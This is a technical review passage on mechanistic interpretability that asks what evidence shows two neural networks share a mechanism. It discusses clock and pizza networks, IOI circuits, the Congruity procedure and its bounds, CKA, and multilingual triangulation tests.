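For p = 59, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead equal to a tenth of the maximum score. For p = 59², the formula gives seven frequencies. The number needed grows with the logarithm of p, as did the number of frequencies in the trained clock, pizza and plain MLP networks. With p = 66, which has exact cosets, the networks favoured frequencies that produce them.

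These successful predictions show that the shared description has some content, but it is loose. It covers almost any network that combines a few waves of different frequencies, and it doesn't specify how the network combines a with b, which is what distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. MLP networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings are an exception, because they use about p/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number so much.

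Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the textbook clock does not arise in practice. They start from the finding that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is a sum of two waves, one in a and one in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency encode only the sum of the two positions, which fills a two-dimensional disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons encode a and b separately, as a torus in four dimensions. In Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance, so both had learned the disc. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side learned the torus.

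They then trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distributions of these inputs for constant and learned attention were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 from the distribution for the MLP with the torus.

This is strong evidence that the first layers are alike, but not that the whole calculations are. The constant-attention and learned-attention networks were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label a very strong difference, although some individual networks overlapped. They also found a few neurons in the learned-attention networks that respond directly to a + b, as expected under the clock algorithm.

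They count even the torus as the same kind of solution, because a disc is a flattened projection of a torus. But flattening loses information. On the 12-hour clock face, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) fall on the same point of the disc but on different points of the torus, so a network using a single circle can tell the pairs apart only if it has the torus.

Whether a constant-attention network and a learned-attention network share a mechanism therefore depends on what one compares:

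| Compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Neuron numbers | No correspondence, since the numbering is arbitrary |
| Frequencies | Vary from seed to seed |
| Shape of the first-layer representation | Nearly the same |
| Response to small changes in a and b | Often different |
| Adding up clues from several frequencies | The same |
| Answers | The same |

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a later study of modular multiplication, cites clock and pizza as evidence that several algorithms can solve the same task. It also cites the unified description.

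Two networks that both use the pizza algorithm can have their weakest signals on different inputs. A circle with frequency 17 gives its weakest signal when a and b differ by 26 or 33, while one with frequency 3 does so when they differ by 10 or 49. An analyst who knows only that a retrained network also uses the pizza algorithm therefore can't tell which sums it is most likely to get wrong.

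## What evidence would show that two models share a mechanism?

Whether two pizza networks with different frequencies "share a mechanism" depends on which of four claims is meant, and each claim needs its own evidence. The claim may be that the models behave alike, have parts with matching roles, use the same intermediate variables to the same effect, or run the same algorithm.

### Four claims and what would refute them

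To show that two models behave alike, an analyst runs both on the same prompts and compares their answers, how strongly they prefer those answers, and their mistakes. Some prompts should be ones where the likely mechanisms would give different answers. For IOI, a second mention of Mary would distinguish a model that counts names from one that looks for the repeated name. A consistent difference between the two models on such prompts would refute the claim that they behave alike.

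To show that two models have parts with matching roles, an analyst has to define each role without using head numbers and then find a part in each model that fills it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role. A part is causally relevant if ablating it damages performance on the task. To establish its role, the analyst has to predict which later values will change, how, and which will stay the same. If no part of one model fills a role, that counts against the claim that the two models share a mechanism. For example, Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads for IOI, although the larger Pythia models do.

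The claim about intermediate variables concerns what the models store, wherever they store it. For example, the claim might be that two models both record whether the repeated name came first or second. If so, swapping that value between prompts, for instance with distributed alignment search, should change the answer in the same way in both models. Reading the value off the activations is not enough, because a network can hold information it never uses. The claim fails if the swap changes only one model's answer.

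The map that locates the variable also has to be simple, because an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves this and reports that nonlinear maps reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. If the map is too flexible, two models may both pass the test without sharing a mechanism.

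Two models run the same algorithm only if their variables also depend on each other in the same way. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice, in which both halves of a motor area show preparatory activity during the delay before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each half could therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. Similarly, two language models could each have two heads with the same roles, but in one model one head could feed the other, while in the other model each could back up the other. Ablating the heads one at a time and then together would distinguish these arrangements. Clock and pizza networks are known to produce the same answers through different dependencies.

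The claims are ordered by how informative they are about the computation, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, two models can use the same variable even if one stores it in a single head and the other spreads it over many.

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Comparing two models' activations gives only associations, so it does not support claims about roles, variables or algorithms, which concern the effects of interventions.

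### Comparing models without interpreting them

Testing the last three claims normally requires interpreting both models first. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to skip that step. In the paper, an interpretation is an account of a model's algorithm, and an implementation is any model that fits that account. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

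Méloux and colleagues found that one circuit can fit many algorithms and one algorithm can fit many circuits, so any single pair of implementations chosen for comparison would be arbitrary. This definition addresses that problem by comparing whole sets of implementations. The hope is that an analyst could show that a small model is equivalent to a large one and then interpret only the small one.

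Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. Changing a component that has no influence on the task should produce another implementation of the same algorithm. Their procedure, Congruity, compares models A and B as follows:

1. Make two variants of A and two of B by changing components that don't matter for the task.
2. Run all four on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
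3. Check whether the two variants of A are closer to each other than the first of them is to a variant of B. The distance is the error that remains after the best linear map from one set of activations to the other, in whichever direction the error is larger.
4. Make the same check starting from B.
5. Repeat many times. Let p₁ be the share of repetitions in which A's variants were closer to each other, and p₂ the same share for B.

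congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

Congruity is 1 if A and B have the same set of variants, because each check is then equally likely to go either way and both shares are 0.5. Congruity is 0 if the two sets are far apart, because both shares are then 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on a task where they knew the answer. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and then check it in different ways, and two that check for duplicates without sorting. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and produced 100 variants of that transformer, with 2 to 6 layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions, training each variant so that interventions on it had the same effects as on the original. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

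Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity with each other. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The 0.43 appears to average a four-by-four grid that includes each algorithm's comparison with itself. If those four entries are close to 1, different sorting algorithms average only about 0.24. Either way, the procedure distinguished closely related algorithms and placed them nearer to each other than to the counting algorithms.

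The six algorithms also show that even identical behaviour is hard to establish. One sorts the list, takes the differences between neighbours and checks whether they are all equal. Taken literally, it accepts a list of ten 3s, because every difference is 0. Another sorts the list in descending order, adds each number's position to it and checks whether the sums are equal, so it correctly rejects that list. The two algorithms disagree on only ten of the ten billion possible lists, so a test on random lists would almost certainly miss the difference.

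For IOI, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its IOI circuit with outputs from a prompt in which the two names were swapped. Average congruity over 200 sentences was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A congruity of 0.13 means that variants of one model were closer to each other than to a variant from the other family in about 94% of checks.

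Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M are equivalent on IOI, so interpreting the smaller one is enough. But an analyst who did that would miss the duplicate-token heads in the larger models. The low score between families is also hard to evaluate. Pythia and GPT-2 small share the three steps of the IOI algorithm but differ in the effect of their copy-suppression heads, so whether an analyst would want a high or low score depends on whether they are interested in the steps or the effects of the heads. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level of comparison depends entirely on which interventions generate the variants.

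A third experiment compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks, predicting the next token of web text and labelling parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which were expected to depend mainly on syntax. The average for the sorting algorithms was lower than 0.48, even though two ways of checking a sorted list surely have more in common than labelling words and continuing text do, so scores from different set-ups are not on the same scale.

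### The choice of variants sets the scale

The good calibration results don't directly validate the IOI procedure. The calibration variants were separately trained networks with different architectures, while the IOI variants were copies of one network, with the same weights but some heads patched.

One would expect patched copies of a model to be much closer to each other than to any other model, which would give low congruity for every pair. The high scores within families need an explanation, and the formula permits one that doesn't involve a shared algorithm. These distances are invented:

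| Between two variants of A | Between two variants of B | Between A and B | p₁ | p₂ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the two sets of variants don't overlap. Patching disturbs B much more than A, so a variant of B is closer to A than to another variant of B. The two errors cancel, so congruity is perfect. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would expose such cases.

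The instability of circuit extraction also affects congruity, because the circuit determines which heads are free to vary. A large circuit leaves few heads outside it, so the variants hardly differ, every other model looks distant, and congruity falls towards 0. With no variation at all, even two exact copies of a model would score 0, because every distance would be 0 and the procedure counts ties as "closer". A small circuit leaves out heads that matter a little, so patching them spreads the variants out and congruity can rise. The effect could be large, since reasonable settings in Mahale's grid gave circuits of 10 to 10,000 edges for one task in one model.

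Sun and Toneva argue that Congruity doesn't require a proper circuit, only components that are individually unimportant. This greatly reduces the computation needed, but it doesn't account for redundancy. If either of two heads is enough for the task, each is individually unimportant, but a variant with both patched can no longer do the task. The replacement values in the IOI test come from a prompt with the opposite answer, so such a variant might even output the wrong name. Checking each variant's accuracy would reveal this problem.

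A direct test would be to repeat the comparison with circuits from several extraction methods. The contrast between the families might hold even if the scores changed. The contrast would be least trustworthy if the circuits were systematically larger in one family than in the other, since that would change the spread of the variants for the whole family.

### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva support the procedure with theorems that link interpretations, circuits and activations. They measure the distance D between two interpretations as the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. Their upper bound is

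D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

- κ₁ and κ₂ are the spreads, meaning the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.
- d is the distance between the two models' activations after the best linear map.
- δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each layer's activations and the model's output are from being linear functions of each other.
- Δ is a limit on how much the two models' outputs differ.
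- ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the activations.

The bound also assumes that at least one implementation of the second interpretation, built on the first model's architecture, has activations of the same quality as the first model's. The lower bound assumes that a small change in a circuit causes at most a proportionate change in the activations, with L as the factor:

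D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

The lower bound rules out nothing, although Sun and Toneva present these bounds as evidence that similar activations are both necessary and sufficient for equivalence. One of their lemmas proves that d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. One can go from the first model's activations to its output with an error of at most δ₁, from there to the second model's output with an error of at most Δ, and then to the second model's activations with an error of at most δ₂. The numerator of the lower bound is therefore never positive, and since distances can't be negative, every distance satisfies the bound.

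The same lemma weakens the upper bound as a test of algorithms. If δ₁, δ₂ and Δ are small, any two models with similar outputs must have similar activations, whatever they compute along the way. Assuming small values treats each layer as little more than a linear copy of the output, which may be reasonable for the last layers. But an early layer in IOI also holds the place, the object and the order of the names, and only part of that can probably be recovered from the output. For such layers, δ is large and the bound is loose.

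A third result concerns p₁, the chance that two variants of A are closer to each other than to a variant of B. For any positive ε, it states that

p₁ ≥ 1 − P(variants of A are more than κ₁ + ε apart) − P(A and B are less than D − ε apart)

A large enough ε makes both probabilities zero. The formula then gives p₁ = 1 even for identical interpretations, for which p₁ is actually 1/2. The argument works if ε is small enough that κ₁ + 2ε ≤ D, but then it applies only to interpretations further apart than the spread of A's own implementations.

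The most useful theorem shows that if analysts may choose any level of description, two models with the same outputs always count as equivalent, because both fit a description that contains only the input and the output. A claim of equivalence therefore needs a level of description fixed in advance. The empirical evidence for Congruity comes mainly from the six hand-built algorithms, since the bounds add little.

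### Similar activations without a shared algorithm

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove for two-layer linear networks that similar activations can occur without similar functions, and the reverse. A simple case shows how. Such a network computes

hidden activations = W₁x

output = W₂ · hidden activations

In a two-layer linear network with weights W₁ and W₂, changing W₂ alone gives a different function with identical hidden activations. Replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, changes the hidden activations but not the function. Braun and colleagues found that networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in their hidden representations, which must be specific to the task. If training favours such robust solutions, similar activations are better evidence of a shared mechanism than these two changes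 suggest.

Activations can also be alike because the easiest information dominates them. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks that learned to report two properties of an input perfectly, one simple and one complex. In the layer just before the output, the simple property explained over half of the variance and the complex one about 5%. Networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the simple one. Networks trained only on complex tasks looked more like networks trained on simple tasks than like each other. In IOI, the names and the sentence template could dominate the activations in the same way, and the signal about repetition could add very little.

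*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the activations of 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. Models with random weights scored higher with each other (0.864) than trained models did (0.612). These results make high CKA poor evidence of shared reasoning, but they don't show that the models reason differently. Pure noise would give a CKA of about 0.91 for 200 problems and 2,048 dimensions, so the gap between 0.951 and 0.906 could reflect the number of problems in each group.

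The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes cases where different measures give different answers about which systems are alike. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plato to Aristotle* that after correcting for chance, CKA largely stops rising with model size, but larger models still more often give an input the same nearest neighbours.

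Congruity uses linear maps, and an unrestricted linear map can fit any two models almost perfectly if each of the 200 IOI sentences contributes one vector of 768 or more numbers. The formal definition of congruity prevents this by excluding maps that lengthen any vector, so the scores may depend on how the software enforces that limit.

Comparing GPT-2 with Pythia is also difficult because the families differ in architecture, tokeniser and training text, while models within each family largely share all three. Any of these differences could produce high congruity within families and low congruity between them. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), for example, attention type predicted the CKA of middle layers better than the developer or the training data did, although a nearest-neighbour measure was inconclusive. To check, one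 could patch the same heads and repeat the comparison on ordinary sentences unrelated to IOI. If the same pattern appeared, it would be a property of the families rather than of how they solve the task.

### Testing a mechanism under new conditions

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a standard based on interventions. The analyst writes versions of a prompt that keep its meaning but change the language, script or style, and extracts a circuit for each. The circuits count as one mechanism if they pass four kinds of test:

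- Ablating the circuit lowers the task score by at least a set amount.
- Patching it with values from a prompt with a different meaning moves the score in the predicted direction by at least a set amount.
- Patching it with values from a prompt with the same meaning in another language has little effect.
- Patching parts that track only the language also has little effect.

For example, a model that translates into French may have to choose a person's gender. Changing "he" to "she" in the English source changes the meaning, so patching in the resulting activations should change the gender in the French. Patching in activations from a German source with the same meaning as the original English should not change the gender. Because activations in two languages may not align, Long allows a learned map to convert them before patching.

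The score is the share of sampled interventions that turn out as predicted. It has to reach a threshold overall and for each language, and the analyst sets the threshold so that few random circuits pass. But patching a random circuit usually changes nothing, so random circuits easily pass the last two kinds of test. If all four kinds are equally common, a circuit that fails every test of a change in meaning can still score 0.75. Requiring a minimum score on each kind would prevent this.

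Redundancy can also cause a genuine mechanism to fail the ablation test. The name movers in GPT-2 small might fail it because backup heads compensate for their loss. Long accepts that several redundant circuits may pass, so passing doesn't show that a circuit is unique.

Long proposes a protocol but reports no results. The planned experiments cover several model families, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, but each test stays within one model, so two models could both pass with different mechanisms. One could extend the rule by treating the second model as another condition. This would involve fitting a simple map between the models on one set of prompts, using it to transfer activations on another set, and checking whether the answers change as predicted. Success would be direct evidence that the models use the same variable, if the same procedure fails for models known to work differently.

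Under Long's rule, researchers reject a circuit that fails in a new condition. Hu and colleagues would also treat the failure as a reason to reconsider the level of description. They recommend looking for what stays the same across seeds, prompts and models, and revising what is being explained when the parts vary but their organisation doesn't. Their examples are the IOI algorithm, which persisted while its heads changed during training, and SAE features, which varied between runs while their subspaces recurred.

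This search can always succeed, because a description that contains only the input and output fits every model that gives the right answers, and a large enough subspace recurs by chance. The analyst therefore also needs to test the description on a model it should not fit. For IOI, one could settle on the three steps after studying GPT-2 and Pythia, write down which swaps should change the answer, and then test a model from a third family and a small network trained to solve the task by counting names. If the counting network also passed, the description would be too coarse to identify a shared mechanism.
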